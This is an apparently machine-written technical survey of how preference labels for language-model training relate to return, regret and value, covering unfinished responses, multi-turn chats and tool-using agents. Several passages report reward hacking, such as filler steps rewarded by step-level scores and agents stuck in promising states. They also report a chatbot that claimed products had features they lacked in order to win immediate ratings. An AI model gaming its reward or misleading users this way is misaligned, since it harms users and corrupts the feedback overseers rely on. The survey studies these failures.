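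The labels differ most after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels whole prefixes rather than single steps, because an error carries over into later steps. Once a prefix has gone wrong, it stays labeled wrong even though its value can recover. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The forecast from a reward model trained to predict the final score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right.

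Written proofs have no final answer for a program to compare, so sampled completions are of little use there. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead obtained correctness labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model wrote each step in both ordinary prose and Lean, without seeing whether its Lean code worked. The first step that failed the check, and every step after it, was labelled incorrect unless a second model judged that only the Lean code was at fault. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

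A small model trained on these Lean labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%, with Claude Opus 5 the best. On ProcessBench, the model trained on PRM800K did better, scoring 83.0 compared with 74.9 for the one trained on the Lean labels. The two benchmarks' definitions of an error partly differ, since ProcessBench does not count a missing justification for a true step as an error if the solution remains valid. The Lean labels are also noisy. When another model audited 30 steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound.

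### When value is fitted as reward

Suppose annotators choose between unfinished texts by how well they expect each to turn out, but a developer fits the return model. Because that model has no term for the future, the fitted reward includes the annotators' expectations. A promising text is then rewarded as if it had already achieved what they expect of it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which this goes badly wrong. An agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. The intermediate state leads to a goal worth $M$ points, but the agent can also choose to stay there. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

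If $M = 20$ and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1/15, a round trip lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points, or about 1.12 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

An agent could instead receive each state's value as its reward. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state is worth about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. The two are close because an agent in the intermediate state has already finished the long wait. Under this false reward, a round trip earns $(16.8 + 18.9)/17 \approx 2.1$ per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 16.8 per step. An agent that maximizes the false reward therefore stays in the intermediate state and never continues to the goal.

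Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, makes the agent get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. For example, if the wait lasts 50 steps on average and only the intermediate state's reward changes, from −1 to +1, staying there earns 1 point per step, while a round trip earns $21/52 \approx 0.4$ points per step.

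They also prove that ordinary preference learning can produce the false reward. In their model, annotators compare single moves from a shared state and choose by bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected plus their own estimate of the end state's value. Because both moves start from the same state, as openings A and B do, only the estimates differ. Given enough comparisons, the usual method learns the value function, shifted by a constant, instead of the reward.

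The proofs concern a toy example, but the researchers point to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and a reward function learned from people rewarded being near the top. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This failure requires a goal that the agent can't reach often and a promising state that it can occupy repeatedly.

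Step-by-step reasoning can meet both conditions, because an answer ends the task and a model can nearly always add another step. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of success and the developer rewards every step with the current value. The model gets 8 points for ten filler steps that leave the chance unchanged, but only 1 for a correct final answer. If the developer rewards the *change* in value instead, the model gets nothing for filler, because the changes add up to the final value minus the starting value. Marklund and colleagues draw the same contrast when they discuss Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper. Rewarding an agent with the exact optimal advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, although agents did poorly in experiments where the learned advantages were only approximate.

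In several experiments, models trained with step rewards produced filler. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as the reward, the trained models only rephrased the question. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports unnecessary steps and nonsensical text, and reduces both by keeping the total reward bounded. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a different way of averaging the step rewards penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one long step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes both patterns and says that neither improves answer accuracy.

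Correctness labels do not remove the danger, because a filler step can be correct. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a language model quickly learned to exploit a reward model trained on human step labels. Their own reward model, trained on another model's judgements instead of human labels, still failed, but less often and less severely. The risk is much lower when a reward model gives a finished response a single score, because a promising passage can then earn credit only once.

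### What to do with unfinished pairs

The cleanest solution is to finish the responses before anyone compares them. If a response hit a length limit, the developer can let the same model continue it or generate a new one with a higher limit. The pair then passes the second check, and the return model is safe to use. If many responses are very long, dropping the affected pairs may take less computation, but this removes long answers more often than short ones and can leave the reward model with few long answers to train on.

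Completing each text once gives only weak evidence about which opening was better. If random writers complete A and B, an annotator prefers the response that began with B about 56% of the time. When the developer needs to judge openings or steps, annotators can read several sampled continuations of each, so that they all see the same continuations instead of imagining their own. The samples should come from the model that will continue the text.

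Measuring small differences takes many samples. With eight continuations each, the gap between success rates of 0.8 and 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the gap. With 64 each, the standard error falls to about 0.08. Sampling this many requires only computation when a program can check the answers, but is practical for only a few important comparisons when people have to read the continuations.

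The remaining option is to estimate the end value with a model. An ordinary reward model won't do this reliably, because training on complete responses doesn't determine how it scores unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, therefore also train on prefixes, treating the beginning of a preferred response as preferred to the beginning of the rejected one. They concede that people find unfinished texts hard to compare. The model learns the probability that a response with one beginning is preferred to a response with the other, given how responses in the dataset continue.

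*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* instead adds a training penalty for the squared difference between the score at each token and the score at the end. The score that minimizes this penalty on average is the average final score of responses that begin with the same text. When the reward models saw only the first half of each response, the largest one's accuracy at predicting which full response people preferred rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and the smallest one's from 48.0% to 63.5%. The test does not measure which first half people would have preferred if they had seen only the first halves. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives each partial text the score of its best possible completion.

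These methods assume different continuations, so they can disagree about the same data. If the four-response dataset contains random continuations, Rashid and colleagues' method gives B a 56% chance of beating A. Forecasting the average final score also favors B, by 3.5 to 3, but scoring the best completion favors A, by 5 to 4. The developer should choose the method that assumes the continuations annotators expected when they compared the texts, or show annotators the continuations the method assumes.

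The developer can obtain such an estimate, written $\hat V$, by first fitting $\hat r$ to pairs of complete responses and then deriving $\hat V$ from its scores for sampled continuations. In the preference model, the score of an unfinished text is then its partial return plus $\hat V$ at its end. The prompt constant cancels even when only one of the two texts is finished, because both the finished text's score and $\hat V$ include it. When later training the language model, the developer should use $\hat r$ alone as the reward, without $\hat V$, so that a good opening is not rewarded until the response is complete.

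## Comparing single turns of a longer conversation

A reply can run to its end-of-text token and still leave the task unfinished, because the user may write back. Two replies to the same conversation history $h$ share a start value, which cancels as before. Their end values, which measure what the rest of the conversation can still achieve, may differ:

$$\text{regret}(y_2) - \text{regret}(y_1) = \left[ R(h, y_1) - R(h, y_2) \right] + \left[ V^*(h, y_1) - V^*(h, y_2) \right].$$

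A complete reply, unlike text cut off mid-response, has usually received some reward already. The return model can therefore confidently predict which of two replies will be preferred, and its prediction can be the opposite of the regret model's.

### A clarifying question and an immediate answer

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without saying which job it is for. The model can write a general letter at once, or it can ask about the job. Assume that the user is predictable, so that each reply leads to one known continuation. (If the user might answer in several ways, chance also enters the comparison, as it does when a model calls a search engine.)

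The immediate answer, a general letter, earns 3 points now and another 2 later through the user's corrections. The question earns only 1 point now, because the user still has no letter, but the letter that follows earns 7. The immediate answer's return for this turn is 2 points higher, so the return model predicts that people choose it with probability 0.881. Over the whole conversation, the question earns 8 points and the immediate answer earns 5. If no other reply could do better, $V^*(h)$ is 8, the question has a regret of 0 and the immediate answer has a regret of 3, so the regret model predicts that people choose the question with probability 0.953.

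The immediate answer scores 2 points higher now but 5 points lower later. The two models rank a pair of replies differently whenever one reply's later deficit is larger than its current lead.

Real annotators may fall between the two models. They may give later turns less weight, or doubt that the language model will make good use of the user's reply. In the last row of this table, the language model fails to use the reply half the time, and when it fails, it earns nothing in later turns.

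| What the annotator counts | Immediate answer | Question | Probability of choosing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| This turn only | 3 | 1 | 0.119 |
| Later turns at 40% of their worth | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| All turns, with a model that always uses the reply | 5 | 8 | 0.953 |
| All turns, with a model that uses it half the time | 5 | 4.5 | 0.378 |

The doubt in the last row is reasonable. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on a question-answering benchmark and found that the models quickly learned when to ask for missing information. Their final answers remained much less accurate, even when they correctly chose to ask. In the cover-letter example, the question is worth asking only if the model uses the user's reply at least 57% of the time.

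If half the annotators count only this turn and half count the whole conversation, the reward model again learns a compromise and scores the question about 0.14 higher.

### The discount factor of zero

Developers commonly train chat models by fitting a reward function to comparisons of single replies, then training the model to write the reply with the highest reward at each turn. Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that this procedure contains an unexplained assumption about later turns.

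In a task with several turns, the best reply maximizes the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$\text{best reply} = \arg\max_y \left[ r(h, y) + \gamma V^*(h') \right],$$

where $h'$ is the history after the reply and the user's next message. Chat training keeps only the first term. If the fitted function really is a reward, dropping the second term amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero.

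The comparisons give no reason to set the discount factor to zero. Each segment contains a single reply, whose reward is multiplied by $\gamma^0 = 1$, so the fitted reward is the same for every discount factor. But the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. In the cover-letter example, the model should answer at once if the discount factor is below 0.4 and ask if it is above 0.4.

The alternative is to suppose that annotators judged regret. The fitted function is then an estimate of the advantage, which already includes the value of later turns:

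$$A^*(h, y) = r(h, y) + \gamma V^*(h') - V^*(h).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to the same history, so the reply with the highest advantage is also the best reply for the conversation as a whole. The developer runs the same code as before and picks the same reply, but no longer has to assume that later turns don't matter. The annotators' choices already reflect whatever weight they gave to those turns.

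The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that annotators gave later turns any weight. If they counted only the present turn and chose the immediate answer 88% of the time, the trained model would answer at once instead of asking its question, whether or not we called the fitted scores "advantages". That is the correct behavior for a model with a discount factor of zero.

In *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, a talk on the same work, Knox (2023) hypothesizes that annotators do judge by regret, and that this unplanned match with the training procedure helps explain why it works so well. But the human data behind the regret model come from people judging how a vehicle moved on a grid, where they could see the goal and the routes to it. An annotator reading a chat has to imagine how the conversation would continue. The success of chat models is also weak evidence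 for the hypothesis, because the best reply for the current turn is often also the best for the whole conversation.

As noted earlier, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that the two preference models coincide because most language-model training is single-step. This holds for tasks that end after one response. It also holds for the training procedure for chats, since both readings give the same loss and the same choice of reply. But if the conversation continues, the two models predict different choices from the same rewards. In the cover-letter example, one gives the question a 12% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 95%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the models can differ when comparisons cover several turns, and that to their knowledge developers have not yet widely built such comparisons into training.

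The procedures also differ when a segment contains more than one reply. Knox points out that a return model with a discount factor of zero ignores every reply after the first. If annotators compared both versions of the cover-letter conversation from start to finish, this model would still score them 3 and 1, even though the annotators had read the much better letter at the end of the second. A sum of advantages over all the turns would count the later replies too.

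The two interpretations also differ for a developer who wants to learn a true reward function and use it with a discount factor above zero. Under the regret model, the developer must estimate the best possible later value, and re-estimate it each time the candidate reward changes. Knox and colleagues say the method they used for this on grids might need a significant extension to handle conversations.

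### Evidence on annotators' foresight

In a later paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) are less hopeful about annotators. They observe that language models often guess what an ambiguous request means when they should ask, and they suspect that the labels cause this. An annotator who sees only the next reply finds it hard to tell how useful a clarifying question will be, and may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much.

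One proposed remedy is to extend the comparison by a turn. The annotator answers the model's question and reads its final answer before choosing between the replies. Because different people can mean different things by the same request, the method adds up their choices, and a tie goes to the reply that answered directly. The conversation ends with the final answer, so the return of the whole exchange includes everything of value, and a preference based on it properly accounts for the question.

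Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. They sampled six clarifying questions for each request and trained language models to prefer the better ones. In one version, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, ranked the questions. In another, the ranking depended on whether each question led to the answers the simulated users wanted. The table gives F1 scores, which compare the models' final answers with the expected ones.

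| Base model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-turn reward model | Ranked by later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later answers added 4 to 6 points over ranking with the single-turn reward model, and the reward model made almost no difference to two of the three base models. If single-turn preferences had measured advantage well, the reward model should have ranked the useful questions higher. But the experiment tested a reward model, not people, and its training data may have contained few clarifying questions. The reward model also chose only between questions, so the results do not show how often an annotator would prefer a question to a direct answer.

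Deciding when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer reached an F1 score of only 24.3. The researchers counted answering directly as the right choice only if the question was unambiguous and the model's direct answer was correct. By this standard, the model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choices with the same share of direct answers.

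Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about people in *RLHS*. They recruited 200 participants to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot whether a product met it. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again.

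One chatbot had been trained on judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. A language model made both sets of judgements in place of a human.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 0.64 |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.23 |

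Regret here has its everyday meaning, and Liang and colleagues measured it by letting buyers return the product. Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. Training on these ratings would not have favored the second chatbot, although it served its users far better.

The participants may have cared a great deal about whether the television would suit them in the end, but their only source of information was the chatbot, which could mislead them. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements sometimes claimed that products had features they lacked. People judged by bootstrapped return, and the reply itself had inflated their estimate of the end value, so training on such judgements rewards a model for raising expectations.

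The regret reading of chat training can therefore fail because annotators may ignore later turns or estimate them badly. Asking annotators to think ahead could help with the first problem but might make the second worse. Liang and colleagues' method doesn't rely on annotators' foresight, because a separate model simulates the outcome and annotators see it before they judge. The chatbot's claims about a product don't affect the simulated outcome of buying it.

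### Training with simulated users

Developers can also estimate the later value of a reply by simulation, without annotators. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) let a language model play the user, continue the conversation several times after each candidate reply, and average the scores of the resulting conversations. The score combines task success, a judge's rating of the interaction, and a penalty for length. If the simulated user is realistic and the simulation runs to the end of the conversation, the difference in this average between two replies to the same history equals the difference in their advantages, with the current model as the baseline. To save computation, *CollabLLM* usually simulated only the next few turns.

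In one of their examples, which closely resembles the cover letter, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but rests on several unwarranted assumptions, while the other is a question about what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness prefers the first reply. Scored on task success alone, both replies get zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the score also includes two or three simulated later turns, the question scores much higher.

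Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with different assistants. Those who used the model trained on simulated conversations were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before the training, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

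The results depend heavily on the simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulators and compared them in conversations with 283 people. An assistant trained with a language model prompted to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. One flaw of the role-playing simulators was that they almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant usually had another chance to correct a mistake when a real user would have left.

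Suh and colleagues also tried single-turn training on histories from real conversations, with the same judges. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant won 57% to 63% of comparisons against each assistant trained with a role-playing simulator, and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The benchmark favours single-turn training because it scores only one reply to a fixed history. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the single-turn one with all five simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Training on a poor estimate of how a conversation will continue can therefore be worse than using no estimate, and even a good estimate brought only a modest gain here.

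The human part of this study also shows how hard it is to avoid single-turn judgements. Participants had five-turn conversations, but at each turn they saw two replies side by side and chose one. The 58% win rate therefore measures how people judged individual replies, perhaps while considering what would follow, and does not compare finished conversations.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant on complete conversations with a learned simulator. The simulator records the imagined user's thoughts and reactions, which the training method turns into coaching notes on particular replies. These notes help show which reply went wrong, which is hard to tell from a single score at the end of the conversation.

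### Adding up learned scores over a conversation

A developer with a reward model trained on single replies might score whole conversations by adding up the model's scores for each turn. If the annotators judged replies by regret, the developer would be adding up advantages as though they were rewards.

This does no harm when the advantages are exact. Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward available in every state is zero, the action with the highest immediate reward is always the best one. No reward is positive and some action always has a reward of zero, so the best possible total from every state is zero. The future therefore makes no difference to the choice of action, whatever the discount factor. Exact advantages meet this condition because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero. In the cover-letter example, asking the question has an advantage of 0 and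 answering immediately has an advantage of −3, so the model asks.

Learned advantages usually don't satisfy the condition, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. Suppose an unnecessary question has a true advantage of −0.5, but the learned scores are all 1 point too high. Each unnecessary question then scores 0.5, so a model can increase its total score indefinitely by asking more of them.

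Scores that are 1 point too low have the opposite effect. Suppose that finishing a task properly takes five more turns, while abandoning it now has a true advantage of −3. Finishing would score −5 in total and abandoning −4, so the model would abandon the task. A model that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn makes neither mistake.

Knox and colleagues looked for this bias in 90 tiny grid worlds. In some, the best policy was to reach a goal and stop, and in others to keep moving forever. Simulated annotators who followed the regret model compared segments of one or two steps. The researchers varied the number of comparisons and whether the annotators made mistakes, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run they used the learned advantages both by taking the highest-scoring action at every step and by treating the scores as rewards and maximizing their sum.

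The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. The researchers had predicted which method would do better from the total score of the best loop, which is the highest-scoring route that returns to its starting point. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up scores can repeat the loop forever. If it is negative, the agent always heads for an ending, even where it should keep going. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two, both methods performed close to the best possible.

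The bias was therefore rare but hard to rule out in advance, because the researchers could not explain what made the best loop positive or negative in a given run. When they shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored zero, the two methods performed identically in all 90 grids. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if annotators had actually judged by return.

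A gentler correction is to include steps after the task has ended. These steps have zero reward by definition, so comparisons that contain them give the scores a fixed reference point. In a separate set of 30 grids, this moved the best score in each state closer to zero and greatly improved the policies of agents that treated the scores as rewards. In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward works in tasks of varying length only if the data include these steps.

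Conversations vary in length, and ordinary chat data contain no steps after the end. Chat data also leave more room for error than the grids did, because comparing replies to the same history leaves a separate constant undetermined for every history. In the grids, segments could start in different places, which tied the scores of different states together. A conversation never returns to the same state, because its history keeps growing, but a model can still repeat a kind of reply that scores above zero. It is therefore safer to use single-turn scores to choose between replies at one turn, and to give a whole conversation its own single score.

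### Labelling replies in conversations

Developers can test whether their annotators look ahead by showing one group only the two replies and another group the same replies followed by the rest of each conversation. In the cover-letter example, both groups should choose the question about 95% of the time if annotators foresee the later turns correctly. If the first group considers only the present turn, it will choose the question about 12% of the time.

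The test needs questions whose answers matter, because if all the questions were idle, both groups would choose the direct answer and the result would show nothing about foresight. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to clarifying questions, kept the best 18 of 54 candidate questions after two researchers rated them on whether the user's answer could meaningfully affect the recommendation.

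*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of ambiguous requests where the value of asking a question can be calculated. An assistant earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for the words it uses and for useless questions. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. If we ignore the deduction for the final answer, a guess earns 0.5 points on average, while asking a question that reveals the meaning, with a deduction of 0.1, leads to a total of 0.9.

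Ta and colleagues define regret as the shortfall from a reference planner, so if the planner asks a question, guessing has a regret of 0.4. Their measure differs from the regret of a segment because it averages over many conversations and the planner need not be the best possible assistant. They report that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in when they stop asking questions, which a score for the final answer alone would not show.

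If the test shows that annotators do not look ahead, the developer can have them compare whole conversations that begin with the same message. Once both conversations have ended, their end values are zero and, with a predictable user, return and regret agree again. The conversations need not be very long, since five turns are enough for 91% of those in WildChat, the collection of real chats that Suh and colleagues used. But annotators have to read more for each label, and a label for the whole conversation does not identify the turn that decided it. To learn more about a single reply, the developer can start both conversations from the same history, give each a different next reply, and let both continue.

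Some single-turn pairs can be compared without extending the conversation. If both replies would end the conversation, or would leave the user equally well placed to continue, the end values cancel and the return model is safe to use. The first pairs to extend are those where one reply asks the user a question and the other answers the prompt, or where one reply makes a promise that only a later turn can test.

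## Comparing agent runs that use tools

When an agent calls a search engine or a booking system, some of the text that follows the prompt comes from outside the agent. The same call can return a useful page one day and an error the next, because services fail and web pages change. Users' replies are also unpredictable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the effect of such an action on the outside world is usually unknown in advance and may be random.

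Two finished runs from the same prompt still share a start value, and both have an end value of zero. That leaves the difference in return and the difference in luck:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \left[ \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r \right] - \left[ L(\sigma_1) - L(\sigma_2) \right].$$

### A failed search and a lucky guess

Suppose a user asks a factual question and a correct answer is worth 10 points. The agent can search, which finds the correct answer 9 times in 10, or guess, which is right 2 times in 10. Searching earns 9 points on average and guessing earns 2, so $V^*(x)$ is 9. An annotator sees one run in which the search failed and another in which the guess was right.

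| Run | Return | Expected return of the decision | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (failed) | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Guess (right) | 10 | 2 | +8 | 7 |

Return favours the guess by 10 points, and regret favours the search by 7. This 17-point difference comes entirely from the luck terms. The return preference model gives a probability above 99.9% that the guess is preferred, and the regret preference model gives a probability of about 99.9% that the search is preferred.

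If the developer runs each option once, such a pair comes up only 2% of the time.

| Search | Guess | How often | Search's lead on return | Search's lead on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 72% | +10 | +7 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 18% | 0 | +7 |
| Fails | Fails | 8% | 0 | +7 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 2% | −10 | +7 |

The search's average lead on return is $7.2 - 0.2 = 7$ points, the same as its lead on regret, because luck averages zero. Luck doesn't cancel out of people's choices in the same way. Annotators who follow return choose the search in about 85% of all these pairs, which the logistic formula converts to a lead of only 1.7 points.

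Luck can affect the total score more in longer runs. The luck in one search has a standard deviation of 3 points here. If the searches are independent, the standard deviation of their total luck grows with the square root of the number of searches, so it would be 12 points for 16 searches.

### Change in expected return

Change in expected return, the measure that keeps the luck that regret removes, is in full

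$$\Delta(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

The failed search scores $0 + 0 - 9 = -9$ and the lucky guess scores $10 + 0 - 9 = 1$, so the guess leads by 10 points, as it does on return. For any two finished runs from one prompt, the difference in score equals the difference in return, however random the tools are, because the start and end values cancel. Only regret, which scores the decisions, gives a different comparison.

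Return and change in expected return differ when a run stops early. Suppose one segment ends just after a search has found the right page, and another ends after a search has failed with no chance to try again. Neither agent has answered yet, so both segments have a return of 0. Both agents made the best decision, so both segments have a regret of 0. The expected return was 9 before each search, and it is 10 after the successful search and 0 after the failed one. The change in expected return is therefore $0 + 10 - 9 = 1$ for the first segment and $0 + 0 - 9 = -9$ for the second.

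Change in expected return assumes that annotators know the odds and the best continuation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that bootstrapped return allows annotators to be wrong about both. They illustrate how change in expected return differs from regret with a grid where a vehicle enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit. They also tested people on this kind of task.

### Chance and hidden facts

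A result can be fixed even if the agent can't predict it. For example, whether a company's archive contains a certain contract is settled before the agent searches for it. According to *TL-GRPO* (2026), tool use is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a state and the agent receives only observations of it.

How much luck a run contains depends on what we include in the state. Suppose the page was always missing from the search index and the guessed answer was always true. If the state includes these facts, the search was certain to fail and the guess was certain to succeed. $V^*(x)$ becomes 10, so the search has a regret of 10 and the guess has a regret of 0. The guess leads by 10, the same lead as when we compare returns, and there is no luck. If the state includes only what the agent had read, the search again has a 9 in 10 chance of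 success and the guess 2 in 10, so the search leads by 7.

If regret is measured against the best decision given all the facts, almost every search counts as a mistake, because someone who already knew the answer would just write it down. An annotator with an answer key can easily judge this way without meaning to. The developer therefore needs to specify whether "the best decision" means the best given all the facts or the best given what the agent knew at the time.

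A recorded environment makes transitions deterministic by returning the same result whenever an agent makes the same call from the same situation. Return and regret then agree for finished runs if both runs used the same recording, the recording covers every call in either run, and annotators judge decisions by the recorded results. If one agent words its query differently and the software sends it to the live search engine, the result again depends on chance. The two measures can also still disagree if an annotator judges the search by its usual success rate.

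### Do people judge decisions by their outcomes?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision more highly because it turned out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but had an 8% chance of killing him. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

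Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The decision maker was either the patient or the physician, and the difference was 0.77 standard deviations for one and 1.1 for the other. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count, though that estimate is imprecise.

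*Twin-2K-500* (2025) found the same effect in a survey of over 2,000 people, with average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. In this version, the operation that failed had carried a 2% risk of death, compared with 8% for the one that succeeded. A later round gave similar results.

People therefore follow neither model exactly. The last group still thought on average that the failed operation had been the right decision, which somebody judging by outcome alone would not. We can describe such annotators by adding a share $w$ of the luck to the expected return of each decision. The failed search then scores $9 - 9w$ and the lucky guess scores $2 + 8w$. The guess scores higher if $w$ is above 0.41, so partial outcome bias is enough to reverse the regret ranking. We can't estimate $w$ for agent runs from the medical ratings, because they use a different scale and concern single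 decisions.

Using outcomes to judge decisions is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence if the decision maker knew something that the judge does not. An annotator who doesn't know how reliable the search tool is can reasonably learn from seeing it fail. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the annotator's best estimate of the success rate is 1 in 3 after one failed search and 2 in 3 after one correct guess. The annotator would then prefer the guess by 3.3 points, even while trying to judge only the decisions. With records of 90 successes in 100 searches and 20 in 100 guesses, the annotator would instead prefer the search by about 6.7 points, even after seeing both runs.

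### Outcome bias in language models

Developers often use language models instead of people as judges. Evidence about how luck affects these models is less direct, because it mostly concerns related tasks. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people.

Nakayashiki's experiment resembles the search example. Eleven models chose between two tools in 256 invented tasks, with a log showing that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A scripted agent had used the better tool and hit a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full log and the last result before choosing a tool for the next run. The fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant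 note instead of the lesson.

The models differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log did not show whether failures were independent, so avoiding the better tool could be reasonable because it might still have been broken. But some of the effect remained where the log ruled this out. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. The experiment measured what models did next, so a model that chooses tools well might still rate the lucky run higher when comparing two transcripts.

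### Preference training with random tools

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, adapt DPO to agents that call tools. Their derivation follows the one for ordinary text, but each tool result adds a term. In the notation used earlier, with the drift penalty included in the values, the return of a finished run is

$$R(x, y) = V^*(x) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + L(x, y).$$

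Comparing two runs from the same prompt cancels $V^*(x)$ but not the luck. Xiong and colleagues focus on mathematics problems that an agent solves by running code. The code determines its output, so the luck is zero and the sum of log-ratios gives the right comparison. Training this way raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on school-level problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on harder ones.

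Xiong and colleagues leave the tokens that the tool produced out of their loss, so the model doesn't learn to write tool results. This masking doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the tool results have already influenced which run the annotator preferred. They warn that their loss is biased if tool results are random, and that it then can't be relied on to find the best policy.

The warning applies when annotators judge by return, which its derivation assumes. Moving the luck term $L(x, y)$ to the other side of the equation shows that the log-ratios add up to $R(x, y) - V^*(x) - L(x, y)$, which is the negated regret. The same loss is therefore correct even with random tools if annotators judge by regret. For ordinary responses, DPO's loss can be derived from either return or regret, but with random tools it can be derived only from regret.

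Suppose the reference model in the search example searches and guesses equally often, the agent's only decision is which to do, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy then searches 99.9% of the time. If the developer collects many pairs, each with one search and one guess, DPO recovers this policy when annotators follow regret. When they follow return, DPO fits the lead of 1.7 points, and the trained agent searches only 85% of the time.

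| How often the trained agent searches | Annotators follow return | Annotators follow regret |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on recorded pairs | 85% | 99.9% |
| Reward model, then training with live tools | 99.9% | 99.9% |

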